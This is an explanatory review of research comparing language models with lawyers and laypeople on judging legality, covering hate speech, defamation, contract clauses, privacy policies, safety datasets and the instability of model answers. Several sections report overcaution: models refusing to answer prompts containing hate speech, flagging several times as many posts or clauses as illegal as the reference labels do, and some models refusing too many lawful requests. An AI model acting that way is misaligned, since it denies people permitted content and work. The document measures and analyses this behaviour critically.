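| Examples only | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
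| Separate prompts with definitions and examples | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The experts' kappa was 0.79, nearly twice the best model score of 0.41. Laypeople scored 0.48 with the decision tree and 0.31 with only the statute. The best model set-ups therefore did about as well as untrained people.

Adding more legal information to the prompt didn't reliably improve the models' results. They did best on average when the prompt gave only the section number, and adding the section's text lowered the average from 0.27 to 0.17. Definitions were the most useful addition, more than doubling the average for separate prompts. The models did worst with examples but no definitions, partly because they often refused to answer when the prompt contained additional hate speech.

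The good results for the section number are misleading, though. Ludwig and colleagues replaced section 130 with sections that were irrelevant or did not exist. The correct answer was then always "no", which would give a kappa of about zero. But Command R+ scored between 0.40 and 0.52 with the wrong numbers, compared with 0.32 for the right one. Qwen 2 scored 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.29. Both models matched the experts' view of incitement better when the prompt cited section 123, which covers trespass, or the non-existent section 1000 than when it cited section 130. Their answers probably depended on how hateful the post was rather than on the section number.

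When the prompt included the text of the wrong section, Command R+'s score fell to between 0.03 and 0.07, as it should have. Including the statute's text therefore made this model's answer depend on the law in the prompt, a benefit that the main scores don't show. Qwen 2 still scored between 0.16 and 0.34.

The researchers also compared each model's answers about free speech with its answers about incitement. They counted a contradiction when a model called a post both protected and punishable, or neither. Command R+ contradicted itself on 60 percent of posts when given only the provision numbers and on 34 percent when given the texts. The figures for Qwen 2 were 27 and 38 percent. Some of these answers may be defensible, since a post that is neither protected speech nor incitement could be a criminal insult.

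The models were much better at judging some parts of the offence than others. When given definitions, Qwen 2 reached a kappa of 0.68 on whether a post called for violence and Command R+ reached 0.52, but neither exceeded 0.05 in any set-up on whether a post incited hatred. Calls for violence usually have recognisable wording, whereas judging incitement requires assessing the post's effect on readers. Laypeople also found incitement difficult to judge in Zufall and colleagues' study.

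### The 2026 defamation task

GermEval, a series of competitions in German language processing, has tested newer models on a related task. The 2026 call for participation, in KONVENS's *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials*, lists a task on sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code. Section 185 covers insults, which are usually opinions. Section 186 covers telling others a damaging factual claim about someone that cannot be proven true, and section 187 covers spreading such a claim while knowing it is false.

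The organisers supplied 3,263 labelled tweets for training, 415 of them criminal, and kept back the labels of another 577 for the final test. The tweets came from a right-wing extremist network. The labels follow a scheme that Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch published in 2019, which has six yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the tweet target a living person, or a group or body that can hold a right to honour?
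2. Is it disparaging?
3. Is it an opinion and not a factual claim? The assessment stops at factual claims, because a court would need evidence of whether they are true.
4. Is it an abusive insult, intended only to defame? If so, it is punishable.
5. Does it contribute to a debate of public interest? If so, it is usually lawful.
6. Is it abusive criticism, intended mainly to offend? If so, it is usually punishable.

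Two participating teams describe the data in detail, but neither identifies the people who applied the scheme (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026, *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*; Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026, *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*). Gnadt and colleagues note that in the 2019 study, laypeople with instructions could apply it with reasonable reliability compared with an expert. The labels follow legal guidelines, but lawyers may not have produced them.

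The 2025 competition used students and research assistants in digital forensics, not lawyers, to label its tweets. *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection*, by the organisers Felser, Spranger and Siegel (2025), reports that there were 88 labellers and that four of them read each tweet. The tasks were to find calls to action, attacks on the democratic order and approval of violence. Agreement between the labellers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.38 to 0.42.

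Both competitions ranked systems by macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for each possible label. Rare labels therefore count as much as common ones.

Steigerwald and colleagues won the defamation task with a macro-F1 of 0.830. They fine-tuned existing models, training them further on the labelled tweets, and combined nine of the resulting classifiers by vote. Fine-tuning beat prompting for every model they tried. In their own validation tests, Mistral-Medium-3.5, the largest, scored 0.711 with an optimised prompt and 0.838 after fine-tuning. On the final test, Gnadt and colleagues scored 0.72 by prompting Gemma-4 26B and 0.74 by fine-tuning the much smaller Gemma-4 E4B.

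Fine-tuned systems also led in 2025, with top scores of 0.87 for calls to action, 0.71 for attacks on the democratic order and 0.87 for violence. In *Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, Ludwig and Altmann prompted Phi-4, Qwen-3 and Command R+ to classify attacks on the democratic order. Their best result was 0.57 on a development set with equal numbers of each label. On the official test set, where 84 percent of tweets contained no attack or criticism, their team's best score was 0.38.

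#### Where example retrieval failed

Lawyers often reason from similar past cases, so Gnadt and colleagues tried giving models labelled examples. For each tweet, they added eight examples from the training data to the prompt. They compared several ways of choosing them, including by shared keywords, by similar meaning and for variety.

Adding examples to the prompt helped, but retrieved examples helped only slightly more than random ones. Across the different prompts, Gemma-4 26B averaged 0.658 without examples, 0.696 with random examples and 0.709 with the best retrieval method. One fixed set of eight examples, the best of 30 random draws, beat every retrieval method, reaching 0.754 when the prompt also contained the six questions.

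Similar wording helps predict a tweet's label in this dataset. A simple program that copied the label of the most similarly worded training tweet scored 0.644, better than most runs of the smaller models. Gnadt and colleagues warn that this shortcut would probably fail on other datasets because the tweets in this one are so alike. The same caution applies to the fine-tuned systems, which may have learned this network's abusive vocabulary along with the legal distinction.

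More detailed legal instructions raised the average score from 0.534 with only the section titles to 0.592 with six separate questions. Ludwig and colleagues had found the opposite for section 130. The results may differ partly because the six questions were also the labellers' instructions, so the models were given the criteria behind the reference labels, whereas the experts in the earlier study had relied on their training. But even for section 130, von Cossel's 2026 Rulemapping system did better than simpler prompts by combining separate questions with explicit logic.

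When Gemma-4 26B was given the six questions separately and without examples, it gave no usable answer for 648 tweets, about a fifth of the total. Its responses were requests for more information about whom the tweet targeted, as a careful lawyer's would be. Many tweets referred to their targets only as "they" or "you". The researchers left the 648 tweets out of the score. With examples in the prompt, the model gave a definite answer much more often.

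### Which way the errors lean

Recall divided by precision shows whether a model flags too many posts or too few, which a low kappa or F1 doesn't. The ratio equals the number of posts the model flags for each post labeled illegal in the reference data.

Over-flagging was already visible in 2023. *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) collected eleven definitions of hate speech from Canada's Criminal Code, four provincial and territorial human rights codes and five social media policies. Ten law students labelled English-language posts, with at least three students labelling each post and the majority deciding the label. Only 22 of the first 488 posts violated any definition. The students then edited other posts to make them violate a definition, and the researchers added harmless posts to build a test set of 2,204.

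GPT-3.5, judging one definition at a time, had an average recall of 97 percent but a precision of only 30 percent, so it flagged roughly three times as many violations as the students. When the prompt also required an explanation, precision fell to 19 percent. GPT-4, which received all eleven definitions at once and had to explain its answers, reached 44 percent precision and 68 percent recall. In one case it cited the offence of advocating genocide against a post that described women as objects, although its explanation didn't support such a serious charge. Luo and colleagues had chosen many of the harmless posts because they looked nothing like the violations, so precision would probably be lower on ordinary borderline posts.

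Gnadt and colleagues' results show the same tendency in 2026 models, with some exceptions. The table is based on their validation tests on the training tweets.

| Model and set-up | Precision | Recall | Tweets flagged per criminal tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B, section titles only | 13% | 99% | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.5, section titles only | 19% | 100% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.5, six separate questions and examples | 42% | 75% | 1.8 |
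| Gemma-4 26B, section titles only | 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| Gemma-4 26B, six questions in one prompt and examples | 45% | 74% | 1.7 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, fine-tuned | 70% | 43% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, six questions in one prompt, no examples | 50% | 11% | 0.2 |

When given only the section titles, GPT-5.5 found every criminal tweet but flagged about two thirds of the whole dataset. Gnadt and colleagues allowed it just enough output for a label and switched off the other models' reasoning modes. The figures therefore measure quick answers, similar to those in the version of Constitutional AI without written reasoning.

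Most of the prompted models over-flagged, but the fine-tuned Gemma model missed more than half of the criminal tweets, so a developer can't assume that every judge model over-flags. In the 2025 violence task, the organisers' prompted Qwen2.5 model also had higher recall (88 percent) than precision (65 percent), averaged over the two labels, while the winning system's recall and precision were close to each other.

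### Mistaking offensiveness for illegality

The most likely cause of over-flagging is that models react to how offensive a post is. Offensive posts are far more common than illegal ones. In DeTox, a German dataset that Demus and colleagues published in 2022, toxicity labels outnumber illegality labels by roughly nine to one. A model that called every toxic comment in such a dataset illegal could find all the illegal ones, but only about 11 percent of the comments it flagged would be illegal.

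Of the 488 posts in Luo and colleagues' study, 70 came from four datasets with existing hate speech labels. Those labels marked 33 of the 70 as hateful, but the law students, applying legal definitions, found only 12 violations. For example, they considered a post complaining about loans to people who could be deported discriminatory, but not hate speech in the legal sense. Most of the eleven definitions were not criminal laws, so even fewer of the 70 posts would have been crimes.

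The test with the wrong section numbers supports this explanation, since models that judged only hatefulness would give similar answers whichever section the prompt named. Ludwig and Altmann found related errors in the 2025 task. Half of the harmless posts that every model misclassified called for violence, but not clearly against the government or its officials, the targets the category required.

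Models may also overestimate how common illegality is. In Gnadt and colleagues' main experiments, half of the examples in each prompt were criminal, compared with 13 percent of the tweets. When they matched the examples to the real proportion, the number of tweets flagged per criminal tweet fell from 4.5 to about one for EuroLLM and from 3.3 to 1.3 for Gemma-4 E4B. Recall also fell, from 85 to 43 percent for EuroLLM and from 80 to 52 percent for Gemma-4 E4B. The mix of examples can't explain why GPT-5.5 flagged two thirds of the tweets, because its prompt contained none.

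Safety training may also contribute. Gnadt and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models with minimal safety training classified hate speech better than those with more. A developer who uses a heavily safety-trained assistant as the judge should therefore check for over-flagging before using its labels.

### Could the reference labels be wrong?

Some apparent over-flagging might come from reference labels that are too narrow. The defamation scheme excludes factual claims, although sections 186 and 187 punish certain factual claims. Gnadt and colleagues' prompts instructed their models to label tweets such as a false accusation of theft against a named person as not criminal. If the organisers labelled such tweets the same way, a model that correctly recognised defamation would lose precision.

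One comparison suggests that this accounts for only some of the errors. Without examples, Gemma-4 26B had a precision of 30 percent when given only the section titles and 35 percent when also given all six questions, including the rule about factual claims. Including the rule removed few of the model's false alarms, although the model may not have applied it correctly.

Given only the section titles, GPT-5.5 flagged about 2,160 tweets, 415 of which were labelled criminal. For its true precision to be 80 percent, about 1,310 more of those tweets would have to be criminal, or 46 percent of all the tweets labelled lawful. An error rate that high in the labels isn't plausible. The best Gemma-4 26B set-up flagged about 690 tweets, 307 of which were labelled criminal. It would reach 80 percent if about 245 more were criminal, or 9 percent of all the tweets labelled lawful. That error rate is conceivable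 under a labelling scheme that leaves out factual claims.

Random labelling mistakes are a weaker explanation, because fine-tuned models could not have reached 0.83 on unseen tweets if the labels had been mostly arbitrary. But a model can learn a consistent mistake as easily as a correct rule, so that score doesn't show that the labels match the law.

The 2025 labels look less reliable, and their errors don't all make models seem too strict. Ludwig and Altmann examined posts labelled "subversive", a category that required a wish to overthrow the government by force. Of those that every model misclassified, about 64 percent called for the chancellor or governing party to leave office but didn't clearly call for force, so the models may have been right to reject the label. Felser and colleagues also question one such label in their own data.

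Unreliable labels can't explain the gap on section 130, where the experts' kappa was 0.79 and no model exceeded 0.41. For defamation, German criminal lawyers could settle much of the doubt by reading a random sample of the tweets that Gemma-4 26B flagged but that were lawful according to the reference labels. The lawyers would not be told which verdict came from the model and which from the labels.

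## Comparing models with lawyers on contracts, privacy policies and requests to assistants

Contract clauses, like insults, contain most of what a lawyer needs to judge them. But void clauses use the same dry language as valid ones, so a model can't identify them by noticing offensive words. This makes contract clauses a cleaner test than insults of whether models can apply the law.

### Employment clauses with and without the law

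Wardas and Matthes (2025), in *LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts*, had five models label clauses as valid, unfair or void. A void clause fails under existing law and court rulings. An unfair clause puts one party at a significant disadvantage but isn't definitely void. Of the dataset's 891 clauses, 697 are valid, 82 unfair and 112 void. If a clause appeared more than once, Wardas and Matthes kept the harshest label.

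Two lawyers from a German firm specialising in economic law grouped the void clauses by the reason they were void and wrote a short rule, called an examination guideline, for each group. Under one guideline, a standard term is void if it generally forbids employees to assign their claims against the employer to someone else. The lawyers wrote 24 guidelines, averaging 27 words each, and listed the 12 laws and 29 court rulings they were based on. The rulings averaged about 3,700 words.

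The researchers tested the models under three conditions:

- **No law.** The models had only the clause and definitions of the three labels.
- **Full legal sources.** For a void clause, the researchers supplied the laws and rulings that made it void. For any other clause, they supplied two randomly chosen sources, on the same topic where possible.
- **Guidelines.** The models received all 24 guidelines with every clause.

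In the last two conditions, the researchers told the models to call a clause void only if the supplied material supported it.

The main score is weighted F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and weighted F1 averages it over the three labels in proportion to the number of clauses with each label.

| Model and release date | No law | Full legal sources | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
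| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Grok-2, December 2024 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 0.37 | not tested | 0.67 |

The best weighted F1 is 0.80, but a program that always answered "valid" would score 0.69, because 78 percent of the clauses are valid. Among the models given no law, only GPT-4o beat that score, by 0.01.

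The results for void clauses alone show more clearly what the legal material changed.

| Model | No law: precision / recall | Full legal sources: precision / recall | Guidelines: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% / 27% | 73% / 37% | 67% / 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30% / 32% | 73% / 49% | 56% / 65% |
| Grok-2 | 22% / 30% | 81% / 49% | 50% / 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33% / 25% | 55% / 54% | 56% / 71% |
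| DeepSeek-R1 | 19% / 91% | not tested | 51% / 98% |

With the full sources, GPT-4o was usually right when it called a clause void, but it missed 63 percent of the void clauses, even though the prompt contained the law that made them void. The guidelines more than doubled its recall with little loss of precision. DeepSeek-R1 instead flagged too many clauses. Without any law in the prompt, it called about 60 percent of all the clauses void, nearly five times as many as were void according to the reference labels. Wardas and Matthes suspect that it is biased towards employees. A model can therefore over-flag text that contains nothing offensive.

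The lawyers derived the guidelines from the void clauses in the test, so every void clause was certain to match one. A developer's written principles would not have this advantage. The experiment therefore shows that models can match a clause to a short rule known to cover it, but not how many void clauses in new contracts the same rules would cover. A developer could measure that by having lawyers write guidelines from half of the clauses and testing models on the other half.

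No model exceeded 20 percent precision on the unfair label, and neither kind of legal material reliably improved precision. The prompt described unfair clauses as ones a court might realistically strike down, so the label covers cases where the law is uncertain. Wardas and Matthes suggest that lawyers recognise such clauses from practical experience, which a list of rules doesn't supply.

Wardas and Matthes conclude that models given full legal sources perform far below human lawyers, but no lawyers took the same test. The models were scored against the reference labels, which count as perfect by definition, and the study gives no figure for how often two lawyers would have agreed on these clauses. It therefore can't show whether 80 percent is close to what another lawyer would score.

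### Questions about privacy policies

Marotta-Wurgler and Stein (2025), in *Can LLMs Read Privacy Policies Like Lawyers?*, measured how much their human readers agreed with each other. Sixteen law students about to start their second year read the privacy policies of 162 firms, along with the terms of use and other documents that the policies refer to. For each firm, they answered 64 multiple-choice questions, such as whether users give up the right to join a class action. They also highlighted the relevant text and rated their confidence for each question.

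Students could answer that a policy was silent on a point. Silence can have legal consequences, because a default rule may apply or the firm may have left out something it had to disclose.

Two students coded each policy independently, and one author reviewed their answers in weekly meetings over ten weeks. The authors corrected mistakes and reworded confusing questions until rewording no longer reduced disagreement. They kept the remaining disagreements, reasoning that lawyers can reasonably read an ambiguous policy in different ways. The students agreed most on dispute-resolution terms and less on data practices. They tended to be less confident on the questions where they disagreed, which suggests they could tell which questions were hard.

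The scoring method suits judge models that give graded labels. It turns the students' answers into probabilities and penalises a model for giving a low probability to an answer that a student chose, so a confident model does well only when the students agree. In simplified form, if the two students split between yes and no, a model that gives each answer 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives "yes" 95 percent has a loss of 1.52. If both students say yes, their losses are 0.69 and 0.05.

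GPT-4 (2023) and Claude 3 (2024) received each policy in full. They did fairly well on simple questions, such as whether the firm tracks COVID-related data or whether the policy rules out class actions. They did only slightly better than random guessing on questions about information sharing and data security, which often require combining several provisions that modify one another.

A model's success on one question also didn't predict its success on another, even when both were about how a firm shares data. So a developer who has checked a judge model on one legality principle can't assume it will apply a similar one equally well.

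### From documents to conduct

In both studies, the labeller had the whole text to be labelled, but a request to an assistant often leaves out decisive facts. A request could also involve almost any area of law, while twenty-four guidelines covered every void clause in the employment dataset.

A void clause in a contract has no legal effect, but an employer who writes one doesn't usually commit a crime. A judge model told to avoid "illegal" content could reasonably count such a clause as illegal or not, so a good score on contracts doesn't show that the model can recognise a crime.

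Researchers who test how models respond to requests often supply the missing facts themselves. *Evaluating Contextual Illegality*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests models on corporate requests that become unlawful in circumstances such as a pending investigation or a bankruptcy filing. The best models consistently carried out the lawful requests and refused the unlawful ones, while some other models refused too many lawful ones. Models that reason before answering did better. These results are encouraging for judge models that have all the facts, but the study measured refusals, and a model can refuse a request without deciding that it is illegal.

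*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether AI agents break EU law while carrying out harmless requests. To make violations easy to check, it examines the values an agent enters when calling a software function, often choices from a fixed list. This removes the need for a judge model only where someone has already worked out which choices are unlawful.

### Who decides that a request is illegal?

Safety datasets contain many requests about crime, but lawyers seldom label them. According to *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), existing safety benchmarks that touch on law tend to be broad and not to use legal standards. For example, GPT-4 wrote the requests for legal, medical and financial advice in the Do-Not-Answer benchmark. Crowdworkers, such as those who rated responses for the Constitutional AI experiments, have usually judged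 harm rather than illegality.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) note in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* that many moderation datasets combine several criteria in a single label. An "unsafe" label might reflect crude wording, a hostile aim or usable instructions for a crime, so a developer can't recover a legal judgement from the label.

Some newer datasets start from legal texts. *SafeLawBench* (2025) bases its safety questions on legal standards because ordinary definitions of safety are imprecise and keep changing. But lawyers haven't necessarily decided whether each item in these datasets breaks the law.

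In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3.1 passages from the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR. For each passage, the model wrote one case meant to be prohibited and one meant to be permitted. The researchers used half of the resulting 2,696 cases to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it when its verdict matched the intended label. Its accuracy on the other half rose by more than ten percentage points. This shows that Qwen3-8B learned to reproduce DeepSeek's distinction between prohibited and permitted cases, which may or may not match a lawyer's.

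Three doctoral students specialising in computational linguistics and law rated how well 50 cases under each law fitted the regulations, among other qualities. The average rating for fit was about 96 percent. But rating how well a finished case fits a rule is easier than deciding from unlabelled facts whether the conduct is lawful.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, also relied on models to label requests about law. The table compares the sources of the labels.

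| Source | What the label records | What assigned it | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Prohibited or permitted under EU law | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Three doctoral students, 50 cases per law |
| Choi and colleagues, legal items | Harmful or unharmful | Three language models | No legal experts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Meets a stated moderation criterion | GPT-4.1's scores and a formula | Five language-processing researchers, 200 texts |
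| Escher and colleagues | Chatbot's answer counts as unauthorised legal practice | Qwen3.8-27B | Two legally trained authors, 102 answers |

### ExpGuard's legal domain

ExpGuard is a moderation model for finance, medicine and law, and its test set includes 540 legal items. Choi and colleagues collected technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful, domain-specific requests around them. They also derived harmless requests from Wikipedia articles.

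Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max then assigned each item to one of 13 harm categories or marked it unharmful. The categories include criminal planning, fraud and controlled substances, but also misinformation and unqualified professional advice, which are often lawful. The researchers kept an item only if at least two models chose the same category and the result matched the item's intended purpose.

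ExpGuard reached an F1 of 94.6 percent on legal prompts and 92.4 percent on responses to them. WildGuard, an earlier moderation model, scored 88.0 and 83.1 percent. The OpenAI Moderation API scored below 1 percent on both.

These scores measure agreement with the three labelling models, not with lawyers. The same models also labelled ExpGuard's training data, which gave it an advantage over the other systems. The filter removed items when the labelling models disagreed about the category, so the test probably contains fewer borderline cases than real traffic.

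Bank professionals who co-wrote the paper checked the financial items, and their labels matched the models' with kappas of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the legal labels are reliable too. That inference is weak because the professionals were reviewing labels the models had already assigned, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch, and because bankers' agreement with the models on financial items is little evidence that the models judge legal questions correctly.

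Some of the paper's examples of harmful requests are not clearly illegal. One is about making a risk-free profit by betting on both sides of an event with different bookmakers. According to the accompanying explanation, this "isn't always illegal", but many betting platforms forbid it. Another is for advice on questioning potential jurors so as to exclude those with diverse viewpoints. In the US, lawyers may generally reject jurors for their attitudes but not for their race or sex, so a lawyer would need to know more before calling the plan unlawful.

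### Applying a criterion about facilitating crime

A judge model also has to apply the criterion it is given, not a similar one. Zhang and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by having models judge the same texts under different criteria, in separate prompts. Under one criterion, a text was unsafe if its author expressed or encouraged a harmful aim. Under another, it was unsafe only if it gave practical guidance or details someone could imitate, so a request for such guidance did not count.

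The researchers based the second criterion on OpenAI's "illicit" moderation category, which covers instructions and advice for committing unlawful acts. But the wording they gave the models refers to "real-world sensitive behaviours" and doesn't mention the law. The experiment therefore tests whether models can distinguish facilitation from intent, not whether they can identify what is illegal.

To produce reference labels, GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, including how much it dealt with harm and how much it gave instructions. A text counted as facilitation if its harm score was above 3 and its score for either instructions or vivid detail was above 4. This formula could misclassify a vivid news report of a murder as facilitation, even though the report wouldn't help anyone commit murder. But when five researchers in language processing labelled 200 texts without seeing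 the formula's results, their majority vote matched its facilitation label 98 percent of the time.

The four models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and AI models, they matched the original combined labels 90 to 94 percent of the time, but the facilitation labels only 63 or 64 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 29 percent of the texts labelled as facilitation, and Qwen2.5-7B found 77 percent.

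The models did worst when the intent and facilitation criteria called for different answers. On ToxicChat, they got both answers right in 6 to 17 percent of those cases, less than the 25 percent expected from tossing a coin for each answer. On the other three datasets, they got both right in 22 to 53 percent of such cases.

In one example, a user asks how to kill someone and get away with it. The request expresses a harmful aim but contains no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 called it unsafe under both criteria. It also labelled a question about which piracy websites to avoid as facilitation. A judge model that makes this kind of error could label a request illegal because it concerns illegal conduct, even if the principle is about whether the text itself helps anyone commit a crime.

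Some of the errors on ToxicChat may be in the reference labels, because the human check pooled texts from all four datasets. But in the two examples, the models were clearly wrong under the wording they received.

### The closest study to lawyer-labelled requests

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored a judge model against lawyers' labels of whether real or realistic requests to assistants are illegal. The closest match is a November 2026 study by Escher and colleagues, which is about chatbots' answers and the unauthorised practice of law. In the US, people who aren't licensed lawyers may generally explain the law but may not apply it to someone's particular situation.

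Escher and colleagues built their test, UPLBench, from 65 court cases about people who had received help from non-lawyers in areas such as immigration and foreclosure. They turned each case into a user's story followed by three requests. They then used the court's reasoning to write rules for deciding when an answer counts as the unauthorized practice of law. In a foreclosure case from Ohio, for instance, a chatbot may explain the usual options but may not recommend which document the user should file.

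The team collected 26,910 answers from 23 chatbots, too many to label by hand, so they used Qwen3.8-27B as a judge. The judge received the conversation, the rules for that request and general guidance on the law, and had to quote the passage that supported its label. To check the judge's labels, two authors independently labelled 102 answers. One author has a law degree and the other had completed a year of law school.

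The kappa between the two authors was 0.78, while the judge model's kappa was 0.62 with one of them and 0.59 with the other. On a separate set of 150 answers labelled by a legal expert, the model's accuracy was 85 percent and its kappa was 0.67. Neither revising the guidance nor adding examples improved that result.

The human kappa may be higher than two outside lawyers would reach, because the two authors had written the rules together. The labels also assume that a chatbot can practise law, which is disputed. In a pending case, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool and not a "person" covered by the statute.

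Four practising attorneys each reviewed ten conversations, but they commented on labels the researchers had already assigned instead of supplying their own. One of their main complaints was that the chatbots didn't ask for essential facts. A personal injury lawyer said the chatbots failed to ask people who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries, which clients often overlook. Lawyers raised a similar concern in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of when models should give legal advice.

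Other comparisons between lawyers and judge models concern the quality of legal answers. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), a judge model ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first on 50 legal questions, while professional lawyers preferred GPT-4.1 mini. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because the lawyers' scores for Gemini (3.96) and GPT-4.1 mini (4.25) were not significantly different. Ratings of answer quality also don't measure legality, since a good answer can describe illegal conduct.

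### How far the evidence carries over

Judging UPLBench items is probably easier for a model than labelling ordinary requests, because each item came with its own rules, drawn from a court's decision on similar facts. A model given only a general principle about "illegal activity" must first work out which law applies. However, Qwen3.8-27B is fairly small and the researchers switched off its reasoning mode, so a stronger model that reasons before answering might agree with lawyers more often.

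The mix of items matters even more. The judge model classed 58 percent of the answers in UPLBench as unauthorised legal practice, whereas probably only a small minority of requests to assistants are illegal. Suppose that a judge model correctly classifies 85 percent of legal requests and 85 percent of illegal ones, in line with the accuracy on the 150 answers. If 4 percent of requests are illegal, only 19 percent of those it flags will be illegal, and its kappa with the lawyers will be 0.26. For half of its flags to be correct while it still finds 85 percent of the illegal requests, it could wrongly flag at most about 3.5 percent of the legal ones.

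## Asking a model the same question many times

Comparisons with lawyers usually use one answer per item from the judge model, so they don't measure how stable its answers are. To measure stability, a developer sends the identical query many times and calculates the share of runs that give the most common answer. If 14 of 20 runs return "illegal" and six return "lawful", the stability for that request is 70 percent. With two possible answers, the minimum is 50 percent.

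How consistently a model answers the same question depends partly on a setting called temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every token that could come next, and the software running the model turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(score / temperature).

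At temperature 1, the software draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures raise the probability of the most likely token. If a model gives "illegal" a probability of 70 percent at temperature 1, that rises to 84 percent at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the answer should be "illegal" every time.

Legal researchers often set a model's temperature to 0 so that it will give the same answer each time. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) had seven models predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and set most of the models to temperature 0 "to ensure deterministic output". Their reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, required a higher temperature. But even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same query.

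### Why answers change at temperature 0

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Language models use far more precise numbers, but they also add many more of them.

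Rounding alone can't explain the variation, because the same additions in the same order always give the same total. A common theory was that a graphics processor runs many calculations in parallel and combines them in whatever order they finish. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab rejected that theory, because the calculation behind each token usually contains no step that depends on which part finishes first. They traced the variation to the number of requests a server handles at once:

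1. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. The processor divides up its additions differently for different batch sizes, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains, so the same request can produce slightly different scores.
3. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the tiny difference can change which one comes first.
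4. The model writes the rest of its answer after a different word, and the text can diverge from there, a process that *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes.

The calculation can therefore be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch a request lands in, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. Thinking Machines Lab also published code that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the software that developers use to run models has begun to adopt this code. Developers who run a judge model on their own servers could remove this source of variation, but those who pay for access to another company's model depend on that company to do so.

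If near-ties cause the label changes, those changes should occur mainly on items where the model gives the possible labels similar probabilities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports this pattern for Jev, a model that returns a probability with each verdict. Over five passes through one grading task, about 3 percent of Jev's verdicts changed at least once, all on items with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A near-tie can affect the verdict at only one point if a judge model answers with a single letter, but at hundreds of points if it writes out its reasoning first.

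### Five hundred cases that divided the judges

The most direct test on legal questions is in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025). Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge had dissented. They left out lawsuits based on state law, since the states' laws differ. They then had OpenAI's o1 model condense each decision into five paragraphs, three on the facts and one with the best arguments for each side. They told it to make both sides equally strong, conceal the outcome and change the names, because models had almost certainly seen the original decisions in training. For each question, they asked the model being tested to think step by step about which party should win.

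The researchers sent each question 20 times to late-2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They set the temperature to 0 and chose the other available settings to minimise variation. They called a model unstable on a question if it chose each party at least once in its 20 answers. They also tested o1, which runs only at temperature 1, on 50 of the questions.

| Model | Unstable questions | Share unstable | Answers matching the court |
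|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 | 50.4% | 46.4% |
| o1 (temperature 1) | 14 of 50 | 28% | Not reported |

The o1 result is surprisingly good for a model at temperature 1, but with only 50 questions the margin of error is 12 percentage points.

The three main models mostly gave unstable answers to different questions. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three, though that is about twice the 11 or 12 expected by chance if the models' instability were unrelated. A developer therefore can't rely on one model to find the requests on which another will be unstable.

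A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers that the same model had given to the same question and found no unsound legal analysis. The answers gave different weight to the arguments. One question concerned a Colorado law that stopped lawyers and others from using records of criminal charges to find clients. The outcome depended on whether the restriction went further than the state's interest required. All three models reached both conclusions when asked repeatedly, with stabilities between 50 and 60 percent.

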